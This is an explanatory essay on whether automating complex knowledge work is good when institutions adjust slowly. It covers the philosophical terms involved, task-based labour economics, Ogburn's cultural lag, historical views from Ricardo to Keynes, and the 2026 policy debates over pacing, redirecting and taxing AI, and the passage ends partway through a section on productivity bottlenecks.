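# Whether automating complex knowledge work is good when society is slow to adjust

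## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Automating knowledge work means using machines, today mostly software, to do mental tasks that people used to do for pay. Earlier machines took over spinning, weaving and threshing, and computers later took over much clerical work, such as payroll. AI systems that read, write and reason have extended automation to complex knowledge work, which takes long training or expert judgement, as in research, law, medicine, software and analysis. People have feared losing jobs to machines for centuries. In the 1930s the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" for the loss of jobs to new technology. He considered it a temporary phase of maladjustment.

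Many economists, AI developers and critics of AI now hold roughly this view. Having machines do difficult mental work is good because more of it gets done, faster and at a lower price. But jobs, incomes and public institutions change more slowly than the machines, and people can lose their livelihoods in the meantime. Governments and firms should therefore slow automation, help society adjust faster, or support people during the transition.

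That view joins three statements, each of which can be true while the others are false. The first is a value judgement that automating complex work is good. The second is a description, that jobs, incomes and institutions adjust more slowly than the technology advances. The third is a recommendation about what to do. A historian who thinks people should go on writing history themselves may reject the value judgement even if the labour market adjusts smoothly. An economist who expects displaced people to find new work within months can accept the value judgement and deny the lag. Two people who agree that automation is good and that institutions are slow can still recommend opposite responses.

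The recommendation depends on causal beliefs as well as a value judgement. G. E. Moore argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that every answer to the question "What ought we to do?" rests on two kinds of knowledge: how much things are worth, and what causes what. Someone who wants to slow the spread of AI in law firms needs to believe that the losses are bad, that the speed of adoption causes them, and that a slower roll-out would reduce them. The last two beliefs are causal, so agreement about values cannot establish them.

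### Three meanings of "good in itself"

People who hold the view often say that automation is good "in itself", which can mean good for its own sake, good other things being equal, or good on balance.

Philosophers mostly use "intrinsic value" for the value something has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the idea with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to have what they need, and that is good, perhaps, because it gives them pleasure. At some point there are no further reasons to give, and the last thing named is good without owing its goodness to anything else.

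On most views, automating complex knowledge work is good only as a means. If an AI system drafts legal contracts, for example, this is good because contracts cost less, so a couple opening a café can afford a proper lease and are less likely to lose their savings in a dispute with the landlord. Moore observed that a judgement of this kind includes a prediction about effects, and that such predictions hold only in general and often only for one period of history. Cheap drafting might do a great deal of good in an economy that moves people quickly into new work and much less in one that does not.

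One could resist this by following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people can value a finely enamelled frying pan for its own sake partly because of the role it plays in their lives (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers her argument). Someone might admire a machine that handles legal language for the same reason. But the appeal to what is good for its own sake can also count against automation. William Frankena's list of such goods includes knowledge and the experience of achievement, and a lawyer may find both in drafting.

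In ordinary argument "good in itself" more often means good other things being equal, so the gain counts in favour and would settle the question if nothing counted against it. Philosophers call this *pro tanto* good. Dancy (2021), in *Good in a Respect*, starts from Pekka Väyrynen's definition, on which a thing can be genuinely good in one respect even if other respects make it "bad all things considered". Dancy considers sixteen accounts of what being good in a respect consists in, and rejects them all. People still manage to use the notion without a theory of it, but Dancy warns against assuming that a thing with a good feature is always better than it would have been without that feature. It may be good to be alone, for example, and better to have company. Similarly, a contract that software drafts alone may be good, and one that a lawyer drafts with the software's help may be better.

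To call automation good on balance is to compare all its effects with those of the alternatives. On Moore's account, judging an action this way requires considering its effects, and the effects of those effects, as far ahead as anyone can see, then comparing the total with what every other available action would have brought about. The alternatives to automating contract drafting this year include never doing it, doing it over ten years, and doing it this year with a fund for the people who lose their jobs.

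Now suppose the software halves the price of a lease, and thousands of small tenants who used to sign without advice can pay for some. Suppose also that law firms in the region stop hiring trainees, that several hundred drafters lose their jobs in a year when few employers are recruiting, and that a decade later there are too few experienced lawyers to catch the software's mistakes. A person can look at all this and say that the cheaper leases are a real good and that introducing the software in this way was a mistake. There is no contradiction. The harm to the drafters does not make the cheaper leases any less good for the tenants, and it may still outweigh them. (Economists have a formal way of comparing the two sides, the compensation test, which asks whether the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain.)

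The recommendation differs from both judgements of value because, as Dancy points out, an action cannot be partly right and partly wrong in the way that a thing can be good in some respects and bad in others. A person can go on thinking that contract software is good in one way and bad in another, but a regulator eventually has to decide whether to license it.

### The economic terms

Economists analyse work by breaking it into tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, treats producing any good or service as completing a set of tasks, and an occupation as a bundle of them. A commercial lawyer, for example, interviews the client, works out what the deal has to achieve, writes a first draft, checks it against the law, negotiates with the other side and answers for the result. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) looks at how much knowledge a task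 requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it demands, and classes it as complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. Filling in a standard confidentiality agreement would count as simple, while drafting the agreement for a contested merger would count as complex.

Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person did. A firm has automated drafting if software writes the first draft and the firm stops paying anyone to write it. Restrepo distinguishes automation from improvements to machines that already do a task. A law firm that replaces its document search system with a faster one may produce more, but it has not taken a task away from anyone. With augmentation, the lawyer still writes the draft, while the software suggests clauses and flags omissions. The same program can be used for automation or augmentation,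 depending on how the firm organises the work.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It does not measure jobs lost. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise the usual measures for capturing technical feasibility but leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt a technology. Lawyers whose insurer refuses to cover machine-drafted contracts have the same exposure score as lawyers whose firm already drafts everything by machine.

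Displacement is the loss of a job, or of paid tasks, because a machine has taken over the work. A junior lawyer who used to bill three days of drafting a week and now bills one is partly displaced, even if the firm keeps them on. Reallocation is the movement of displaced workers into other jobs, often after retraining, such as a drafter becoming a compliance officer at a bank. How easily people can move affects who bears the loss. In Restrepo's model, drafters who can move easily compete for work with people in neighbouring occupations, so they all share the fall in demand and each bears a small part of it. If drafters cannot move, they bear most of it themselves.

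An invented example shows the difference between two more terms, productivity and labour share. A firm sells 100 contracts a month at $1,000 each and pays for 400 hours of lawyers' time at $150 an hour. Its productivity, or output per hour of work, is 0.25 contracts an hour. Its wage bill is $60,000 and its sales are $100,000, so its labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is 60%. Software then cuts the time per contract from four hours to two and a half, which raises productivity by 60%, to 0.4 contracts an hour.

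The effect on the lawyers depends on how many contracts customers buy. If the firm keeps selling 100 contracts at the old price, it needs only 250 hours, pays $37,500 in wages, and its labour share drops to 37.5%. If it lowers the price to $800 and sells 200 contracts, it needs 500 hours and pays $75,000 out of $160,000. The lawyers as a group then work more hours and earn more than before, but their share still falls to about 47%. Workers can therefore earn more without keeping their part of the gain, and a falling labour share does not prove that they are worse off. Economists calculate the labour share of a whole economy in the same way, as the part of national income that workers receive in wages and benefits.

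Output per hour also leaves out what the software cost. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital together, accounts for it. If the licence costs nearly as much as the hours it saves, output per hour rises sharply while total factor productivity barely changes. Restrepo similarly warns against treating a firm's rising sales per worker as proof of higher productivity, since the firm may only be using more machinery per worker.

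### Why a job can lose tasks and survive

In the example with 200 contracts, drafting took less time, but the lawyers' hours grew because customers bought more. A job can also survive without a large rise in demand if its tasks are hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help with one task while a person still does both, or do that task alone while a person does the other.

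Garicano and colleagues call a job a weak bundle when its tasks separate easily. AI takes over the task it can do, and the job narrows. A company that sells standard confidentiality agreements online might hand all the drafting to software and keep staff only to answer customers' questions. If customers would not buy many more agreements at a lower price, the company needs fewer people. In a strong bundle, the tasks do not separate. The lawyer who drafts a merger agreement has to know why the other side objected to a clause the night before, so the software makes that lawyer faster and leaves the job whole. Garicano and colleagues therefore argue that counting exposed tasks gives an incomplete picture, because labour markets set prices for jobs, not tasks.

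According to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, a bundle of tasks may hold together because actions must be synchronised, because knowledge from one task carries over to another, or because employers can measure the results only jointly. In law, for example, a client who loses a contract dispute often cannot tell whether the drafting or the negotiation was at fault, and so prefers one lawyer who is responsible for both.

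A job that survives automation may still change a good deal for the person doing it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, stress that automation changes how much each remaining task matters. If software takes over drafting, a lawyer who drafts meticulously but negotiates poorly loses, and a colleague with the opposite strengths gains, although both keep the same title. New tasks can also appear, such as checking the software's drafts. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a common idea in the research is that technology replaces people in some activities, raises the value of what they do alongside it, and creates new tasks that partly offset the displacement.

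Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In a law firm, the trainee who wrote a partner's first drafts may lose their job even though the partner, who negotiates and signs, keeps theirs.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for society's delay in adjusting to new technology, a pattern he saw across modern life. Ogburn distinguished material culture, meaning machines, buildings, raw materials and goods, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adapt to it. When material culture changes, these customs, laws and institutions have to change too, but they usually do so later. Until they do, old rules govern new conditions that they do not fit.

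Ogburn's most detailed case was compensation for accidents at work in the United States. When people worked mainly on farms with simple tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, under which an injured person sued whoever was at fault, worked reasonably well. Railways, mines and factories caused many more injuries, but courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, or if the worker or a fellow worker had been careless. Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by some point between 1850 and 1870. No state had such a law in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48 had one by the start of 1922. Taking 1915 as the date of adjustment, Ogburn put the lag at about half a century. Germany and Austria had passed such laws in the 1880s, so the machines alone did not determine how long the lag lasted.

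Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. People come to regard established ways of doing things as right and press others to conform. An institution may also have to fit several parts of life at once, and the parts that have not changed keep it from changing. Ogburn allowed that a society could in principle adapt its institutions in advance, though this would take unusual planning and prediction. He also warned that lags would pile up if material change kept getting faster.

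The weak point of the idea is the starting date. Anyone can look up when a law came into force, but the year in which a country *should* have passed it is a matter of judgement. Critics called the concept subjective for this reason. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes its long appeal to the same feature, which let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. This problem also affects present-day talk of an adjustment lag, the time by which incomes, skills and institutions trail a change in technology. The claim that unemployment insurance lags behind AI means both that it has not changed and that it should have, so the description already includes some of the value judgement.

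Contract software shows where such lags could arise. A firm can install it in weeks, but a student who entered law school expecting to start out drafting contracts still has years of study left, and the rules on who pays for a defective machine-written contract may have to wait for a court case or a new statute. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that most economic models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy once it has settled down again. This leaves out the period in between, when displaced workers go through unemployment, find that their skills do not match the vacancies, and face wages that are slow to adjust.

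## How the distinction is used in arguments about AI and jobs

The English economist David Ricardo also compared the economy before and after a new machine, and for most of his career he thought that everyone benefited. He withdrew that opinion in 1821, in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo had believed that labour-saving machinery was a general good whose only drawback was the trouble of moving capital and workers from one trade to another. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. Wages would hold up and stockings would get cheaper. This is close to the modern view that automation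 is good and society needs time to adjust.

The chapter's counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before, but after taking the usual £2,000 profit out of the goods, has only £5,500 for the next year's wages instead of £13,000.

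The harm here comes from a lack of money to hire workers, not from slow adjustment. Even if the dismissed workers were willing to move anywhere and do anything, the money that would have paid them has gone into machinery. Ricardo concluded that workers were correct to think that machinery often hurt them. He expected owners to hire again eventually, as cheaper goods let them save more, and he still opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He added that he had imagined a sudden invention only to make the principle clear, and that real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings. His reassurance therefore depends on the speed of change, which people now dispute in the case of AI.

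Oscar Wilde blamed ownership for the harm machines did to workers. In an 1891 essay, reissued as *The Soul of Man* (1900), he found it tragic that people began to starve as soon as they had invented a machine to do their work. When one man owns a machine that does the work of 500, he keeps everything it makes and the 500 go hungry. Wilde argued that if everyone owned it, everyone would benefit. On this account, a slower roll-out would not help much, because the owner would still keep the product. Wilde's enthusiasm for machines also did not cover expert work. He wanted them to mine coal, stoke steamers and clean streets so that people could make and read beautiful things. Anyone who extends his argument to machines that write has to explain why it still holds when machines take over some of the activities for which he wanted to free people.

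Keynes, by contrast, argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that technological unemployment arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. He expected the unemployment to pass but thought habits would adjust more slowly, and wrote of his "dread" at asking ordinary people to discard within a few decades instincts bred into them over countless generations. He suggested sharing out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Unlike Wilde, he reasoned about average living standards and did not ask who would own the machines.

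### The American automation commission

In 1964, after a decade of persistent unemployment, the US Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and the chairman of IBM, Thomas Watson. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

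*Technology and the American Economy* (1966) argued that machines helped determine which people, in which trades and towns, lost their jobs, but that total demand for goods and services mostly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. If output per hour rises by 3% a year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% to keep unemployment steady, or slightly less if working hours are getting shorter. Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by only 2.4% a year, and its commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. After the government cut taxes in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% while technology kept advancing.

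The commissioners concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, guarantee families a minimum income, run a national computerised system for matching people to jobs, and help families in declining areas to move. In an introduction that was not part of the official report, their chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technology.

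The report took a calm view of the speed of change because its studies suggested that a major discovery might take as long as fourteen years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy. Most of what would matter in the next ten years was therefore already visible. Even so, Reuther and four colleagues complained that the report lacked urgency and said that the remaining obstacles were political.

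### Hastening full automation

Mechanize, a San Francisco company, is among those who now call automation good, and it wants automation to happen faster. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks such as fixing a faulty program. AI laboratories buy these simulations and train their models on the resulting grades. When the founders launched the company in April 2025, they measured the potential market by what workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and said they wanted to automate the whole economy "as soon as possible" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*).

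In October 2025, the founders set out their reasons in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that full automation is inevitable because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. They say countries can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but many countries built nuclear weapons, which have none. They expect tools that merely assist people to lose out because they are a poor substitute for full automation. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. The founders also argue that full automation is desirable and that people should hasten it, because it will bring medical cures and a burst of invention worth more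 than the jobs.

The recommendation depends almost entirely on the claim about desirability. The founders concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, and people worried about adjustment need only a delay. Even if full automation is certain to arrive, a country that reaches it in forty years instead of ten has thirty more years to change its schools and taxes. To justify haste, the founders would have to show that waiting harms people more than rushing harms displaced workers. Waiting could, for example, mean that a cure comes too late for some people. The founders assert that waiting does more harm, but they do not estimate the harm on either side.

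In Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, Barnett says that if society becomes much wealthier, the gain "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". This resembles the compensation test, which a change can pass even if the losers never receive anything. As of June 2025, the company had offered no detailed plan for the people who would lose their jobs.

Other critics dispute the claim of inevitability. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit grants that humanity coordinates poorly now but thinks it may learn to do better, in which case past failures to control technology are weak evidence that future attempts will fail.

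### "We Must Act Now"

In an 88-word statement published on 13 July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers predicted that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They wrote that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards are both possible. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand what is coming, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

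The press release for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. More than 200 people had signed by the day of release, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported that nearly 2,000 had signed within the week, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* also lists the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. Axios attributed the broad support to the text, which the organisers had kept "tight and vague".

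The argument for preparing rests on the belief that AI may leave societies little time to adapt. Korinek pointed out that steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades, and that AI may give them only a few years, so that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The commissioners of 1966, by contrast, had believed that people would see a technology coming years before it could do much damage. If Korinek is right, uncertainty is a reason to start early. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that the case for starting now does not depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones.

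John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. He wrote that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and that he was glad no one had steered the steam engine. Noah Smith, an economics writer, explained in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that he declined to sign because the text named no policy, and people would assume he supported any measures the organisers later proposed.

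Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* rewrites the statement, keeping the call for research but asking leaders to build the capability "to respond quickly and effectively" instead of steering AI in advance. This approach doesn't require predicting the technology, but it works only if governments can react soon after the damage appears. Ogburn's history of accident compensation gives some reason for doubt, since American states took about half a century to act.

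### Slowing down, for which reason

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts heavy job losses and wants AI development to go more slowly, but the job losses do not seem to be his reason for wanting a slowdown. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He expected this wave of automation to be harder to absorb than earlier ones because AI improves so quickly and can do so many kinds of mental work, which leaves displaced people fewer similar occupations to move into. His remedies for job loss included better data on displacement, persuading firms to use AI to do more instead of to cut staff, and progressive taxation.

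His proposals of November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concern safety. He wants a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks and give outside testers access, and that lets the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That may be long enough for evaluators to find a dangerous flaw, but it does very little for a law student with two years left to study or a legislature that has not begun to reform unemployment insurance.

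Amodei's case for slowing down needs the premise that models can improve faster than people can check them. A case for slowing down to protect workers needs a different premise, that slower change would spare them more harm than delaying the gains would cause everyone else. Economists have built models of the best speed of adoption to address this second premise. Someone could accept either premise and reject the other.

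### Redirecting the technology

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed "We Must Act Now", rejects the idea that automation is good in itself. He wrote that good AI has to complement people, and that the present pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most mental work, is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He had felt unable to sign the first version of the text, so the organisers changed it after approaching him. He said the closing words about steering AI were what he had argued for over more than a decade. Brynjolfsson likewise wants AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". The two disagree about much else. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Acemoglu has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and that many of his projections have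 puzzled Brynjolfsson.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) uses a medical example to illustrate the choice between automation and collaboration. CheXpert, a program that reads chest X-rays, gives a radiologist its best statistical guess. If she disagrees, she can accept the guess or ignore it. A program designed for collaboration could discuss the disagreement with her, and they might reach a diagnosis that neither had considered. On this view, automation brings a real gain, but a collaborative tool would bring a larger one.

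The case for redirection depends on people being able to tell in advance which designs will complement workers, and Smith disputes that they can. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether steam power would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and salaries in radiology then boomed. Radiologists prospered even though some of the software was designed to automate their judgement, which is a problem for advocates of redirection because the designers' intentions did not determine the effect on jobs. Smith also asks who would decide which inventions to encourage, and expects that any panel of experts would reward and punish them almost at random.

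Acemoglu's side could reply that steering AI does not require anyone to predict every use. A hospital can buy software that shows the radiologist where its reading is uncertain, and governments can end tax rules that favour machines over employees, without a panel that approves inventions. These measures are more modest than redirecting AI as a whole, and they do not answer Mechanize's argument that fully automatic systems will eventually undercut tools that need a person.

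### Full employment

Gene Sperling, who advised presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, thinks that most of these arguments neglect the question of what governments should aim for. His answer in *On AI*, an essay of 20 November (Sperling 2026), is "It's full employment, stupid!", adapted from the slogan of Clinton's 1992 campaign. He mainly criticises universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, which Silicon Valley leaders have long proposed as a response to mass job loss. He thinks adopting it would mean accepting permanently higher joblessness instead of fighting it. He sees the same fault in newer plans for an "AI dividend", such as a national version of the Alaskan fund that invests oil money and pays residents a yearly share.

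Sperling's argument depends on two premises. The first is that a job gives people something that an equal payment would not. Someone who values work only for the income will find a generous dividend just as good, and perhaps better. The second is that governments can keep jobs available even while machines improve quickly. The commissioners of 1966 thought so, but by their arithmetic, faster productivity growth requires faster economic growth. If AI raised output per hour by 6% a year and the labour force grew by half a percent, output would have to grow by about 6.5% a year just to keep unemployment steady. The American economy grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year in the boom of the early 1960s.

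A government can avoid part of this problem by hiring people itself. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposes a mass employment programme funded by a tax on AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and points out that businesses justify their spending on AI by promising to spend less on labour. His plan revives the commission's idea of an employer of last resort and adds a source of funding.

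### Who has to get ready

Saying that society is not ready for AI blames governments, schools and workers for failing to prepare, and seems to excuse the companies that build the technology. Critics see this as a way of shifting responsibility. AI developers decide which occupation to automate first, when to release a system and how much to charge for it, while much of the cost falls on public budgets and on employees who had no say. Economists call such a cost an externality, and few people would sympathize with a factory that polluted a river and then complained that the towns downstream had not built filters.

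Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize reply that someone will create systems that automate knowledge work whatever any one company does, and that the only choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others. This answers the objection that society is slow to adjust only if a company's work makes no difference, in which case there would be little point in founding one. If Mechanize does bring full automation forward by a year, it is partly responsible for people having a year less to adjust.

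The other reply is stronger because an AI company cannot run unemployment insurance, rewrite a law curriculum or tax its competitors, and if it holds back alone, its customers can go elsewhere. This explains why Amodei asks for legislation that would bind every leading developer. Whether a company supports measures that would cost it money, such as Casar's tax, may help show whether it is shifting responsibility or asking for help with a problem it cannot solve alone.

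Governments can use more than one kind of measure. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible responses into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, and its title calls for using them together. But the mix people favor still depends on whom they hold responsible. Someone who blames the builders will look first to brakes and to taxes on AI companies, while someone who blames slow institutions will look to retraining and benefits.

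### Those who expect little displacement

All these recommendations assume that AI might displace a great many people. Sceptics accept that automating complex work is good but deny that society faces an unusual problem. *The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, bases this view on rising demand and on the difference between a task and a job. More people create film effects today than before computer graphics, and even if a program can draft a tight legal brief, a law firm would still have to reorganise a great deal to do without most of its lawyers. Smith adds that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about what they were before ChatGPT, and suspects that the best economic policy may be to do nothing.

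In a Wall Street Journal survey that beSpacific (2026) cites, eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Even with no net change, millions of people could have to find new work, for example if AI destroyed ten million jobs and created ten million others in different towns and occupations.

Today's flat economic figures are also hard to interpret. At a meeting of the Economic Strategy Group (2026) in August, Brynjolfsson said that output, productivity and employment had barely moved, and his research suggested no imminent "jobs apocalypse". He attributed the delay to what he calls the productivity J-curve, in which firms must first invest in fitting a new technology into their work, so the effects take time to appear in national statistics. Smith could cite the same figures as evidence that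 AI complements workers, and the figures alone do not show which explanation is right.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, said in October 2026 that if he ran the council now and had to choose between today's AI systems and twenty staff members with doctorates or working towards them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Many friends and former colleagues objected. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) replies that he may be wrong but is not obviously wrong, and that sceptics who deny the risks make it harder to discuss the problem and face difficult choices. His example partly supports the sceptics, since he does not expect AI to replace the senior economist who advises the president. But senior economists learned to give that advice by doing the work he would hand over to AI, and the council would still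 need people who had learned to give it.

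## How automating work raises output, and when it adds little

If Furman's council gave its junior economists' work to AI, the gain would depend on how much of the budget pays for that work and how much less the AI would cost. The same two quantities matter whether one firm automates a task or thousands do.

Suppose an engineering office needs 100 hours to design a footbridge, with 40 spent on structural calculations and 60 on visiting the site, agreeing the route with the town and checking the plans. Then the office buys software that does the calculations. If it lowers its price, the town has money left over, perhaps for a second bridge. If it keeps its price, the owners have more to spend or invest. The engineers can use the 40 hours saved per bridge to design other bridges or work for someone else. Output rises because people use the freed time and money to make things that would not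 otherwise exist.

### A rule for small changes

Economists estimate the effect of a small change by multiplying two numbers:

productivity gain = share of costs affected × proportional cost saving

Restrepo derives a version for automation, in which the share of costs affected is wages' share of costs times the share of paid work that machines take over. Suppose wages make up 60% of an industry's costs, and software takes over a tenth of the paid work and does it for 30% less. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.8%. The gain is small if the country spends little on the automated work, however capable the software is.

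In 2024 Acemoglu used this kind of calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. The same calculation can produce either estimate, as these invented figures illustrate. If AI affects 5% of costs and cuts them by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 points a year over a decade. If it affects 20% of costs and cuts them by 35%, the total is 7%, or 0.7 points a year.

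Acemoglu's figure is now mostly out of date, because it depends on what AI could do and what it cost when he made the estimate. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis found that the price of AI models' output had fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their study included in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026). But even free AI has a limited effect if people still have to do the rest of the work.

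### The work that is left

A second formula allows for large savings. Let *s* be the share of work time that machines take over, and *c* the cost of that work afterwards as a fraction of its old cost. Then:

gain factor = 1 / (1 − *s*(1 − *c*))

In the engineering office, *s* is 0.4. If the software halves the cost of the calculations, *c* is 0.5 and the 40 hours shrink to the equivalent of 20. A bridge then takes 80 hours instead of 100, so the office can design 1.25 times as many in the same time. If the software is free and instant, *c* is 0, a bridge takes 60 hours, and the office can design 1.67 times as many. Better software cannot raise output further, because the site visits, meetings and checks still take 60 hours. In computing, this is called Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

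For these two cases, the simpler rule gives gains of 20% and 40%, which is fairly close to the formula's result in the first case and well below it in the second. The formula also shows the value of automating more of the job, since software that halved the cost of 80 of the 100 hours would give the same factor of 1.67 as software that did 40 of them for free.

The formula assumes that the engineers spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks. If the town wants only one bridge and nobody else hires them, the country gets the same bridge as before and some engineers sit idle. Output per hour worked still rises by 67%, because 60 hours now produce what 100 did. Measured productivity can therefore rise without the country producing more. Part of the gain from automation arrives only when people move into new work, so slow adjustment makes the gain smaller as well as hurting the people who lose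 their work.

### So-so automation

A firm has a reason to automate a task as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a person. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to process a claim. A machine that does it for $9.50 saves 50 cents, and one that does it for $1 saves $9, but the clerk loses $10 of work either way. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the $9.50 one "so-so" technologies, because they displace the worker completely but free little money to spend on other things. In Restrepo's model, automation can lower the real pay of the people it displaces only if the savings are small and those people cannot easily move to other tasks. If either condition fails, their pay rises.

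Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, warns about mediocre AI in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026). His interviewer describes a company that replaces its call-centre staff with an AI that is only passable. Customers get worse answers, the staff lose their jobs, and the company comes out slightly ahead. Jones agrees that this is the nightmare scenario. He wants any AI that takes over a task to be extremely good at it, because the service then becomes abundant and cheap, and people's incomes buy more. His example is farming, which once employed about half of American workers and now employs about 2%, but produces far more food per hour of work.

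Automating the call centre could even leave the country worse off. If the AI saves the company $1 a call but each caller spends an extra ten minutes getting an answer, the callers may lose more than the company gains, and the company's accounts don't include their time. A program that does the job very well avoids this problem, but it still displaces the staff. Jones's optimism therefore depends on displaced workers finding other jobs, as he says.

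Many machines have been much better than so-so. American industries that went from no industrial robots to ten per thousand workers raised their value added by 12.5% while cutting employment by 6.25%, according to a study that Restrepo reviews. But even a good machine may add little at first. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that if machines improve gradually, firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

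In their March 2026 revision, Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. At that rate, a machine that processes a claim for $9.50 would do it for less than $5 after twenty years, if a clerk still cost $10 per claim. The clerk loses the work at the start, but most of the gain comes over the following decades. If AI instead went quickly from being unable to do a task to doing it for a few cents, the saving would come at once.

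### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that extra output from one does little to make up for a shortage of another, just as a spare steering wheel does not make up for a missing tyre. They measure how easily tasks can replace one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions and 1 or above if it could manage without any one of them.

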